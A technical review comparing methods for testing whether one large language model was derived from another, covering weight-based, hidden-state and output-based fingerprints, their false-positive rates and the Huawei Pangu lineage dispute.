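Tang and colleagues compared TrFP with REEF, CREF, AttnDiff and two methods that compare weights, PCS and ICS. They used the 56 models from their re-test of REEF, which give 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. PCS doesn't work on quantised models, so its figures cover 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs. For every method, they counted a score of 0.5 or more as a sign of lineage.

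| Method | What it compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | True-positive rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Concept responses | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
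| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

TrFP was the only method that classified every pair correctly. Its average score for unrelated pairs is still well above 0, so some convergence remains in the updates between layers. This may be because some texts cause large updates in most models.

The specificity results reflect the cutoff as much as the methods. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.988, so a cutoff of 0.95 might have worked much better for it than 0.5. The comparison doesn't include AUC or any other measure that avoids a fixed cutoff, so it is unclear how much AttnDiff's scores for related and unrelated pairs overlap.

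AttnDiff's 28.6% corresponds to 192 of the 672 unrelated pairs, exactly the share made up by six of the 21 pairings between families. AttnDiff would have produced this figure if it had separated one unusual family from the other six and failed on all the other pairings.

Tang is also the first author of the CREF paper, which makes CREF's low score more credible, since the team had no reason to run its own earlier method badly. TrFP's perfect score calls for more caution because the team tested different combinations of the three descriptors on the same 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs used for the main result, and had no separate models to confirm the final design. This probably didn't affect the result much, because ρ and *e* without δ also classified every pair correctly. Net distance alone wrongly flagged about 7% of unrelated pairs.

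TrFP also depends less on the probe text than REEF does. Tang and colleagues tested it on five text collections, including TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, with Qwen2.5-14B as the source. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B scored well above the six unrelated models on all five, although the scores varied between collections.

### Whether derived models keep the property

TrFP's scores stayed above 0.999 for six models fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B, including Llemma. They fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 for five of the six pruned descendants, on which REEF had scored as low as 0.42. Merging lowered them further, to about 0.8 between the merged model EvoLLM-JP-7B and the three models it combines.

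A thief who knows the method can try to train away the property it measures. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models with an added penalty for resembling the source's trajectory. The score fell almost to −1 on the thief's own probe texts but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's private texts, and stronger penalties damaged the models. AttnDiff reports a similar attack on one Gemma 2 derivative. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 prompt pairs, the score fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on those pairs but stayed at about 0.99 on new ones. Both defences work only if the probes are private, which makes it harder for an accused developer to check the result.

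### Why AttnDiff's unrelated models score 0.16 or 0.75

The AttnDiff team reported an average CKA score of 0.1647 for unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues reported 0.751. The two teams agree closely about derived models. CodeLlama scored 0.989 in the original and 0.986 in the re-run, and all the pruned versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.98 in both. Both teams describe using ordinary CKA, so the estimator doesn't explain the gap for unrelated models either.

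Tang and colleagues made their own 60 prompt pairs. The choice of prompts matters, since in the original study, shortening them from about 30 words to 10 raised the average for unrelated models from 0.16 to 0.34. The position of the changed word may explain this, though neither team tested it. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so changing the last word of a prompt alters only the end of the attention matrix, while changing an early word can alter most of it. If the changed word's position varies a lot from prompt to prompt, every model will show large changes on the same prompts, and CKA will rise regardless of lineage.

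The 0.1647 figure comes from scoring eight models, four of them versions of Qwen2.5, against Llama 2-7B. Llama 2 may be unusually unlike other models. When Liu and colleagues ran CKA on hidden states, Llama 2-7B-chat scored 0.37 and 0.42 with two unrelated models, but four pairs of models from different developers, none including Llama 2, scored between 0.68 and 0.91. The original REEF study also used Llama 2 as its source and found low scores, whereas Tang and colleagues' seven families don't include Llama 2.

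AttnDiff chose its prompt length and number of singular values by comparing results on the same eight unrelated models. With one singular value instead of three, the average for the unrelated models was 0.27. Settings that separate these eight models may not separate others.

The original paper's results suggest that 0.1647 is too low as a general baseline. In a wider test with 36 derived and 33 unrelated models, AttnDiff caught every derived model at a cutoff of 0.25, but its precision was 0.8182, so eight unrelated models must also have passed. Its AUC was 0.9883, against 0.9867 for REEF, an advantage of about two out of 1,188 possible pairings of a derived and an unrelated model.

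FuseLLM can be used to check AttnDiff, as it was for REEF. Under AttnDiff, FuseLLM scored 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.785 with MPT. AttnDiff also uses CKA, so the triangle inequality applies, and the score between Llama 2 and MPT should be between 0.73 and 0.84 if all the scores come from the same prompts. But the paper reports 0.219 for that pair in another experiment. Either the two experiments used different settings or one of the figures is wrong. A score of 0.73 or more would be close to Tang and colleagues' average for unrelated models.

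The evidence doesn't show which of these causes matters most. If Llama 2's unusual geometry were the only cause, its score with MPT would be low in both experiments, so the prompts or some other setting must also affect the score. Running the original prompt pairs on Tang and colleagues' seven families would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models. Until someone does this, a tester shouldn't treat 0.1647 as the score to expect from unrelated models.

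### Same architecture, different data

Liu and colleagues tested FNF on OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which REEF's developers had also used as controls with the same architecture but different training data. OpenLLaMA scored 0.2061 against Llama 2-7B-chat, and Amber scored 0.3015, which reaches the threshold for a weak correlation. Liu and colleagues still count Amber as unrelated because the match didn't appear in every passage.

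Amber's score is less worrying given that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B, which come from different companies, scored 0.3765. In these few cases, sharing an architecture didn't raise the score above that of other unrelated models. But this test doesn't show that FNF is better than REEF, since CKA also gave OpenLLaMA and Amber scores below 0.5. FNF did better on pairs such as Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, which scored 0.86 on CKA and 0.26 on FNF.

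FNF has more trouble with models from the same developer, as these scores from the study show:

| Pair | Relationship | FNF score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Both fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B | 0.96 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Both fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B | 0.596 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Same architecture, partly different data | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Two generations from one developer | 0.575 |
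| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Solar uses Mistral's weights, with added layers | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Two sizes from one developer | 0.537 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and a copy with half its weights pruned | Direct descendant | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Two sizes from one developer | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B | Different companies | 0.377 |

Liu and colleagues treat the Qwen and ChatGLM pairs as correct detections because their aim is to identify a model's family. Under a definition based on weights, however, two sizes of Qwen2.5 are separate models unless the developer made one from the other, which is why Tang and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated. By that definition, FNF can't reliably separate inheritance from a shared recipe, since it gives Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B a higher score than Llama 2 and its own pruned copy.

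### The missing control: a different random start

None of these tests includes the most valuable control, a pair of models known to share their data and recipe and differ only in their random starting weights. The closest pair in the TrFP comparison is Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which come from the same developer and generation and probably share much of their data. TrFP scored them below 0.5 even though their hidden states had a debiased CKA of 0.798, which is its strongest evidence so far. But the two models also differ in size, and models of the same size might follow more similar routes. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 are closer still, but it is unclear whether ChatGLM3 started from ChatGLM2's weights, so their FNF score of 0.58 could reflect either inheritance or convergence.

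TrFP could mistake convergence for inheritance because its descriptors use only the lengths of vectors, which rotation doesn't change. If one model's hidden states were the same fixed rotation of another's at every layer, TrFP would give the pair a score of 1, whether a thief had rotated a stolen model or independent training had produced the same arrangement. Real training runs don't match this case exactly, but Bali and colleagues found that hidden states were more consistent across random starts than the attention heads that feed into them. Models that differ only in their random start may therefore come closer to this case than models from different companies do.

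Stanford's five GPT-2 models and the full-seed variants of Pythia-160M could already be used to compare retrained models directly with fine-tuned copies. They are much smaller than the models in current disputes, so a method that works on them might still fail on larger ones. But a high score between two models trained from different seeds would be enough to show that a method can mistake convergence for inheritance.

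## Lineage tests that compare weights

The four methods above ignore the order of a model's neurons and hidden dimensions. A tester who has both models' weights can use that order as evidence. It comes from the random starting weights, so two models that learned to behave alike from separate starts should still have unrelated weights when compared position by position. Convergence therefore hardly affects this comparison. But pruning, long retraining or a simple reordering can make a true descendant look unrelated too.

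### Why separate starts give unrelated coordinates

Suppose one model represents "cat", "dog" and "lorry" by the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and another by the same vectors rotated by 90°, which are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The distances between the words are the same in both models, so CKA is 1. If the second model's later layers compensate for the rotation, its outputs will also be identical to the first's. Yet each word's two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.

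Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why training doesn't remove differences in the orientation of models' hidden spaces. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces prediction error. Rotating the whole hidden space, together with all the weights that read from it or write to it, doesn't change the predictions, so training doesn't push the model in that direction. A model therefore keeps roughly the orientation of its random start throughout training, and a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's.

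The argument is exact only for training methods that treat all directions alike. Most large models use AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately and can let the orientation drift. Zhang and Goldstein have no proof for AdamW, but they report very strong matches between models separated by trillions of tokens of AdamW training. The numbering of positions is less at risk, because AdamW treats every position alike.

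The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The standard deviation is about 0.016 for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and about 0.00001 for a list of 7 billion weights. In practice, cosines between unrelated models are somewhat higher, possibly because some weights, such as the LayerNorm weights in the Upstage dispute, aren't centered on 0.

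A weight test detects whether two models started from the same weights, which is a slightly broader relationship than derivation. Zhang and Goldstein count two models trained separately from the same random weights as related, so a test would be correct not to classify Pythia's mislabelled "weight-seed" models as independent.

### HuRef's two scores

HuRef, a fingerprinting method from 2024, supplies the PCS and ICS scores in Tang and colleagues' six-method comparison. PCS lines up the corresponding weights of two models and takes the cosine between them. ICS first combines the weights into quantities that reordering can't change. One of these is a table

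*E* *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *E*ᵀ

where the rows of *E* are the embedding vectors of some chosen tokens, and *W*_Q and *W*_K are the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others. If someone reorders the hidden dimensions with a matrix *P*, then *E* becomes *EP*ᵀ and *W*_Q becomes *PW*_Q. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity, *P* cancels, and it cancels on the other side too.

The average PCS of 0.034 for unrelated pairs is expected, because their coordinates are unrelated. ICS does not depend on how the coordinates are numbered, so its average of 0.003 needs another explanation. It compares entries for the same pair of tokens in the same layer, and unrelated models may not perform the same computation in the same layer. Tang and colleagues also used 4,096 rare tokens. Training seldom updates the embeddings of these tokens, so they may still be close to their random initial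 values. This would fit the finding by Bangachev and colleagues that models agree less about rare words.

Both scores missed some related pairs at the 0.5 cutoff, and their results for descendants of Llama 2-7B show why:

| Descendant | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 |
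| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, pruned only | none | 0.030 | 0.572 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, pruned only | none | 0.023 | 0.450 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | continued after pruning | 0.022 | 0.289 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects either score. After 500 billion tokens of further training, ICS falls almost to the level of unrelated pairs. PCS falls to about half but stays far above its average for unrelated models, so a cutoff lower than 0.5 might safely identify such descendants. Pruning removes dimensions and breaks the correspondence between the remaining ones, which pushes PCS below its average for unrelated models, though ICS still provides some evidence of lineage.

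Reordering a model's hidden dimensions is a much easier way to evade PCS. When Tang and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B, PCS between the original and the copy was 0.043, while ICS remained 1.

Published PCS figures for the same models conflict. In SELF, Zhang, Xu and Zheng reuse the REEF paper's scores of 0.025 for WizardMath and 0.011 for CodeLlama, whereas Tang and colleagues measured 0.9996 and 0.533. The difference may come from how each team aligned the weights. CodeLlama, for example, has a larger vocabulary than Llama 2, so its embedding matrix has extra rows. A program that joined all the weights into one list would shift every weight after those rows. A low PCS is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the tester has checked the alignment.

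ICS has a different weakness because its result depends on the tokens the tester picks. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far, to search for tokens that would make Llama 2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B look related. After 100 generations, the similarity between their HuRef feature vectors had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed. HuRef also turns these vectors into images that people can compare by eye, as Xu and colleagues describe, and the two models' images came to look alike too. An accuser should therefore have to use tokens that someone else chose or that were fixed before the dispute.

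### Recovering the numbering

A tester can also try to undo the reordering. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, does this with the embedding matrices alone:

1. Take the embedding vectors of all tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the rotation that brings one model's vectors closest to the other's.
3. Find the reordering of dimensions that is closest to this rotation.
4. Measure how well the two agree by adding up the rotation's entries at the positions the reordering selects. The total, *T*, is *d* for a perfect match, and for a random rotation and a fixed reordering it is typically within 1 or 2 of zero.
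5. Compute the p-value *d*! · exp(−*T*²/2). The factor *d*! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having searched all of them.

The correction is enormous, but a real match provides enough evidence to outweigh it. For *d* = 4,096, the p-value drops below 1 only when *T* exceeds about 245, which is 6% of its maximum. At *T* = 300, the p-value is around 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰. On LeafBench, where REEF reached an AUC of about 0.88, MDIR classified every pair correctly.

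These p-values assume that the rotation between two unrelated models is equally likely to be any rotation, and the argument for that assumption is incomplete for models trained with AdamW, so a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰ can't be a literal error rate. MDIR does avoid having to either trust the numbering or discard it, at least when a thief only reorders, rescales and retrains the weights. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that other combinations of changes could escape it.

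### SELF: comparing how matrices stretch space

Other methods discard the numbering and keep a coarser property of the weights. This trade-off recurs throughout lineage testing. AttnDiff, for example, recognises even pruned descendants, but in Tang and colleagues' test it also gave high scores to unrelated models. SELF falls between AttnDiff and PCS.

SELF relies on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. Swapping its columns gives rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). The cosine between the two lists of entries is 0, but both matrices have singular values 3 and 1. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns does not change its singular values, and small changes to its entries change them only slightly. However, comparing singular values cannot distinguish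 two matrices that have the same ones, even if they transform inputs differently.

To compare two models, Zhang, Xu and Zheng do the following:

1. In each of the first eight layers, compute *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ and keep its 256 largest singular values.
2. Compute *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K and keep its 256 largest eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn. These stay the same even if a thief multiplies *W*_Q by an invertible matrix and undoes the effect in *W*_K.
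3. Scale each list to length 1, so that only its shape matters.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two models' lists. The total is a distance, so a low value means that the models are alike.

| Pair | Relationship | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 3.4 |
| Llama 2-7B and Llemma-7B | Long further training | 12.7 |
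| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Long further training | 21.0 |
| Llama 2-7B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, pruned only | Pruned | 23.3 |
| Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 34.5 |
| Cerebras-GPT-1.3B and GPT-2 Large | Unrelated | 43.4 |
| Cerebras-GPT-1.3B and Pythia-6.9B | Unrelated, same training data | 141.8 |

In the main experiment, all related pairs scored below 21 and all unrelated pairs above 34, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng set the cutoff at 24. The pruned model, from a later experiment, scored 23.3, just under the cutoff. On LeafBench, SELF recognised 97.9% of related pairs at a cutoff that also accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 98. ICS recognised 88.8%.

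Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, which made the two families look alike in TokenPrint's test. Here, the distance between their attention spectra is the third largest of the 45 pairwise distances among the ten unrelated models. This is encouraging, though it shows only that shared data didn't make the spectra similar in this one pair.

SELF can also distinguish closely related models. R1-Qwen-7B is at a distance of 3.4 from its true base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is 13.2 from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. By the triangle inequality, R1-Qwen-7B must be at least 9.8 from Qwen2.5-7B, so SELF would rank the true base as closer.

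How well the test separates related from unrelated models depends heavily on which weights it uses. Zhang, Xu and Zheng define the margin as the distance between the closest unrelated pair minus the distance between the furthest related pair. A negative margin means that some unrelated models were closer together than some descendants were to their source. The margin was 11.3 in the first eight layers, −1.0 in the middle eight and −10.3 in the last eight. With the value and output matrices, which determine what attention writes into the hidden state, it was −8.1. They had reasons for preferring early query and key matrices, but they calculated these margins on the same models they use to demonstrate the method. They also chose the cutoff of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on LeafBench.

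The results leave out a useful comparison between two models from one developer, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen1.5-7B is among the unrelated models for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2.5-7B. Baichuan2-7B is 70.0 from Qwen2.5-7B and 48.9 from Qwen1.5-7B, so by the triangle inequality the two Qwen models must be at least 21.1 apart. Their distance could therefore be on either side of the cutoff.

### A spectral test with more unrelated pairs

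He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compress the spectrum much further. They use the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each neuron in a feed-forward block passes on its signal. For each layer, they calculate the effective number of directions in which the matrix stretches its input. This number is 1 if a single direction dominates and rises to *r* if the largest *r* singular values are equal. They average these numbers within eight bands of depth, giving each model a profile of eight numbers, and compare two models by the squared correlation between their profiles.

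Two random lists of eight numbers have an average squared correlation of 1/7, or about 0.14. In the first experiment, 14 unrelated pairs averaged 0.09 and none exceeded 0.23, while 15 related pairs all scored above 0.91, so the scores appeared to separate the two groups perfectly.

He and colleagues enlarged the test to 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs. At a cutoff of 0.9, the method identified 27 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 unrelated ones, a false-positive rate of 4.4% and a likelihood ratio of about 20. Independent random profiles would pass that cutoff only about once in 3,000 pairs, so some unrelated models must follow nearly the same curve through their layers. The first experiment was too small to reveal this problem reliably, because at that false-positive rate a set of 14 unrelated pairs would contain no false positives about half the time.

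Neither set included models trained with the same data and recipe but different random starts, the pairs most likely to have similar profiles. Gurnee and colleagues found that layer-by-layer neuron statistics recur across separate training runs, which is a reason to expect false matches between such models.

### Refusal directions

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use hidden states, but their test depends on the numbering in the same way as PCS. They run 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and take the difference between the two average hidden states in each layer. They scale each difference to length 1, average them over the middle 90% of layers and scale the result to length 1 again. They call this vector the refusal direction and compare two models by the cosine between their refusal directions.

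The refusal patterns of eight independently trained models had pairwise cosines between −0.018 and 0.031, and Xu and Sheng conclude that these patterns are unique to each model family. But the average absolute cosine over their 28 pairs is 0.012, the same as random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give. Two models could represent refusal in exactly the same way and still score about 0, as in the example with the cat, the dog and the lorry. Mismatched coordinates alone would produce this result, so it is not evidence about whether models refuse in different ways.

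A control could test this directly by replacing the harmful and harmless prompts with, say, French and English ones. Unrelated models should again score near 0, and descendants should again score high. Xu and Sheng didn't run such a control. Cosine similarity also requires vectors with the same number of dimensions, but Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 hidden dimensions and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. The method as described has no step for matching them.

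The fingerprint is still useful for lineage. A score far from 0 is good evidence of shared coordinates, and therefore of a shared starting point. In a comparison of six Llama-3.1-8B derivatives, the pruned model had cosines of only 0.29 to 0.34 with the others, but even 0.29 is about 19 standard deviations above chance. In a larger test, the method matched all 76 derivatives to the correct family out of six. Like PCS, it is vulnerable to a thief who shuffles the hidden dimensions, which would reduce the score to about 0 without hurting the model's performance. Xu and Sheng didn't test that.

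### Layer statistics and the Pangu dispute

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE turns on the coarsest statistic of all. Yoon and colleagues, who published under the name Honest AGI Community, calculated it as follows:

1. In every layer, compute the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices. This gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last.
2. Shift and scale each curve so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
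3. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curves by interpolation.
4. Correlate each curve with its counterpart in the other model and average the four results.

Reordering weights doesn't change their standard deviation. The statistic can also stay the same after upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward blocks consist of several alternatives that handle different tokens. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is not, so deriving Pangu from Qwen would have required upcycling, which would have left the attention matrices in place.

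Pangu's correlation with Qwen2.5-14B averages 0.927, with 0.867 for the query curves, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Other pairs typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, which is still a lot of resemblance for models that share no weights. Under the simple assumption that each curve is a common trend plus independent variation, the correlation equals the share of the variation that comes from the trend, so about a third to two thirds of the pattern would be common to most pairs.

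Yoon and colleagues validated the measure on models with a documented parent, including Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama-3.1-70B and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from Qwen-1.8B. The curves stayed very close in each case, which is evidence that derived models score high. Their evidence about unrelated models is weaker because, apart from Pangu, the models they list come from the Qwen, Llama and OLMoE families, so few pairs have similar designs but different developers. They call the chance of a close match between independent models extremely low but don't calculate it.

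Zhang and Goldstein ran the only independent test of the measure, using it as a baseline on LeafBench. It had an AUC of 0.995 and recognised 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 94.3% for HuRef. They were promoting a rival method, so they had no incentive to overstate this one's performance, and their result supports Yoon and colleagues' claim that the statistic carries information about lineage.

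The LeafBench result doesn't settle the Pangu case. The benchmark's seven base models form only 21 pairs, however many fine-tuned copies it contains. Zhang and Goldstein report rates rather than scores, so their result doesn't show how often unrelated models reach a score of 0.927. LeafBench also lacks the pair that matters most here, a model and another company's independent imitation of its recipe.

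Yoon and colleagues showed that the public weights of Huawei's model and Qwen2.5-14B have unusually similar attention statistics, and that such similarity usually accompanies derivation. They also allege that Huawei upcycled Qwen2.5-14B and continued its training, that its technical report misrepresents how it built the model, and that pressure to promote its own chips may have motivated this. The paper contains no training records, code or testimony to support these allegations. Huawei's denial, which Reuters reported, is also a statement rather than a test.

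A comparison that uses the numbering would be much more informative. If Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, Pangu's attention matrices should still share Qwen's orientation, which copying a recipe wouldn't reproduce. Zhang and Goldstein say MDIR should detect upcycling, and they report matches after trillions of tokens of training, which is relevant because Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion. Comparing the embeddings might not be enough, since Pangu uses a different tokenizer and Yoon and colleagues suspect that Huawei replaced some of the vectors. The tester would then have to align the attention matrices. Yoon and colleagues extracted these from the public weights but report only their standard deviations.

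## Lineage tests that compare outputs

Yoon and colleagues could examine Pangu's attention matrices because Huawei had published the weights. Many commercial models are available only through an API, where a tester can see their outputs but not their weights. Some APIs return just the generated text, so the tester has to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Others also return probabilities for the next token, often only for the 20 most likely tokens.

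The order of neurons in a model is arbitrary, so the weights of independently trained models won't line up even if the models learn similar representations. Outputs lack this protection against convergence. The word "Paris" is the same in every model, and two models that know the same facts will give the same answers about them, whether or not they share a lineage.

### Why easy prompts are poor evidence

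Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and agree on slightly more. If a fine-tuned copy repeats 95% of its source's answers, the likelihood ratio for a matching answer is only 0.95 / 0.81, or about 1.2.

On the questions the source gets wrong, the unrelated model picks the same wrong option only 0.1 / 3 = 3.3% of the time. If the copy repeats 95% of the source's answers on those questions, it is about 28 times as likely as the unrelated model to match the source. Testers therefore look for prompts on which the source does something unusual.

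This calculation is too optimistic, because models' mistakes are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found substantial agreement, especially between accurate models. In the HELM benchmark results, two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. The study found no publicly stated relationship between them.

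Models often choose the same wrong answer partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to fail together.

Models from rival companies also make some of the same mistakes, though the evidence for a particular pair can be limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. But the study had only 12 shared wrong answers to analyse, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

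A fairer baseline accounts for how likely models are to choose each wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates this baseline from all the models in the comparison except the two under test. For each question, it calculates how often two wrong answers from those other models match, then multiplies that rate by the probability that both models under test are wrong, given that at least one is.

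For example, suppose one model is wrong 40% of the time and the other 50%, independently. Both are wrong 20% of the time and at least one is wrong 70% of the time, a ratio of 0.29. If the other models' wrong answers coincide 80% of the time, the expected score is 0.23, and if they coincide a third of the time, it is 0.10. An observed score of 0.23 would be unremarkable in the first case but more than twice the expected value in the second.

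*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that no single baseline is correct, because whether models agree "too much" depends on what independence should look like and on which models and questions are in the sample. In a lineage dispute, an accuser can therefore make ordinary agreement look suspicious by choosing easy questions or comparing the suspect only with weak models.

### Open-ended answers

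*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often write very similar responses to open-ended questions, even though these have no correct answer. The responses sometimes had long passages in common. The study tested more than 70 models, with 50 responses per model to each of 100 questions in the main analysis. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a related finding by Wenger and Kenett, who gave models and people standard creativity tasks. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after adjusting for how the responses were structured.

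Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute part of this. The 2025 study's best-known example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, and the re-analysis contradicts that. The study also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity. That baseline has the same fault as shuffling the inputs for CKA, since two answers to one question will resemble each other more than answers to different questions, whoever wrote them. With a stricter baseline, much of the similarity disappeared but some remained. Changing the prompt also made the responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

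### A shared curve with different settings

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin looked at word statistics, which are similar across models but not identical. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), they collected text from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered the same 100 prompts, covering news, biomedicine, law, code and social media. They split all the text with Llama's tokenizer, ranked the tokens from most to least common, and fitted the curve

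frequency = *C* / (*r* + *q*)ˢ

Here *r* is a token's rank, *q* flattens the top of the curve, and *s* determines how quickly frequency falls further down the ranking. The curve fitted every model well, with an R² above 0.94 in 34 of 36 fits. Human text follows the same kind of curve, so a good fit isn't evidence of lineage.

The fitted *q* ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1. On these curves, the most common token appears about 4.4 times as often as the tenth most common in Mistral's text and about 3.0 times as often in GPT-5.1's. When Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin resampled each model's text, *q* had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.10, and they conclude that the models are cleanly separable.

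That holds for the extremes but not for every pair. Claude's *q* was 1.74, only 0.11 above Mistral's, a difference of about one to three standard errors. Their values of *s* (0.95 and 1.00) may help separate them. The subject of the text also changed the curve more than the choice of model did, so GPT-5.1's news writing looked more like Qwen's news writing than like its own code. A tester would have to give both models the same prompts.

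The study, by two employees of a company that develops the method, did not measure a false-positive rate. It also did not include both a model and its descendant, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning preserves *q* and *s*.

### LLMPrint: choices near a tie

LLMPrint deliberately creates prompts on which the source model is almost undecided. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, reason that a slight preference between two words is an accident of a model's weights, which an unrelated model has no reason to reproduce. The method works as follows:

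1. Choose 300 pairs of words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog".
2. For each pair, write an instruction to output a random word and add 20 filler tokens.
3. Use the source model's weights to search for better filler tokens, replacing them over 1,000 rounds. The goal is a prompt on which the source slightly prefers the first word and gives little probability to words outside the pair.
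4. Send the prompts to the suspect. If the service returns probabilities, read the preference directly. Otherwise, ask 100 times per prompt and count the two words.
5. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect has the same preference as the source.
6. Repeat this for 13 unrelated models and set the cutoff at their average plus 1.64 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 5% of unrelated models should pass.

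LLMPrint was tested on five source models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen3-8B, SmolLM2-135M and DeepSeek's R1 distillation of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model) and on 463 post-trained and 230 quantised models derived from them. Using text alone, it recognised between 81% and 98% of derived models and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. It also recognised 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama-3-8B. Most of the descendants it missed had lost a good deal of general ability during modification.

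The near-zero false-positive rate rests on few independent comparisons, because the unrelated suspects for each source were descendants of the other four sources. The 373 unrelated post-trained models for Llama-3-8B, for example, come from only four starting points. For post-trained suspects, the false-positive rate was above zero only when the source was Qwen3-8B (1.5%) or the DeepSeek distillation (0.6%), which both have Qwen ancestry. Those rates reflect only about eight models, but they are what we would expect if models from the same developer are harder to tell apart.

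The results also depend on the number of samples. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of queries to 200 per prompt, the false-positive rate for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3%. This is surprising, because more samples should make a measurement more accurate.

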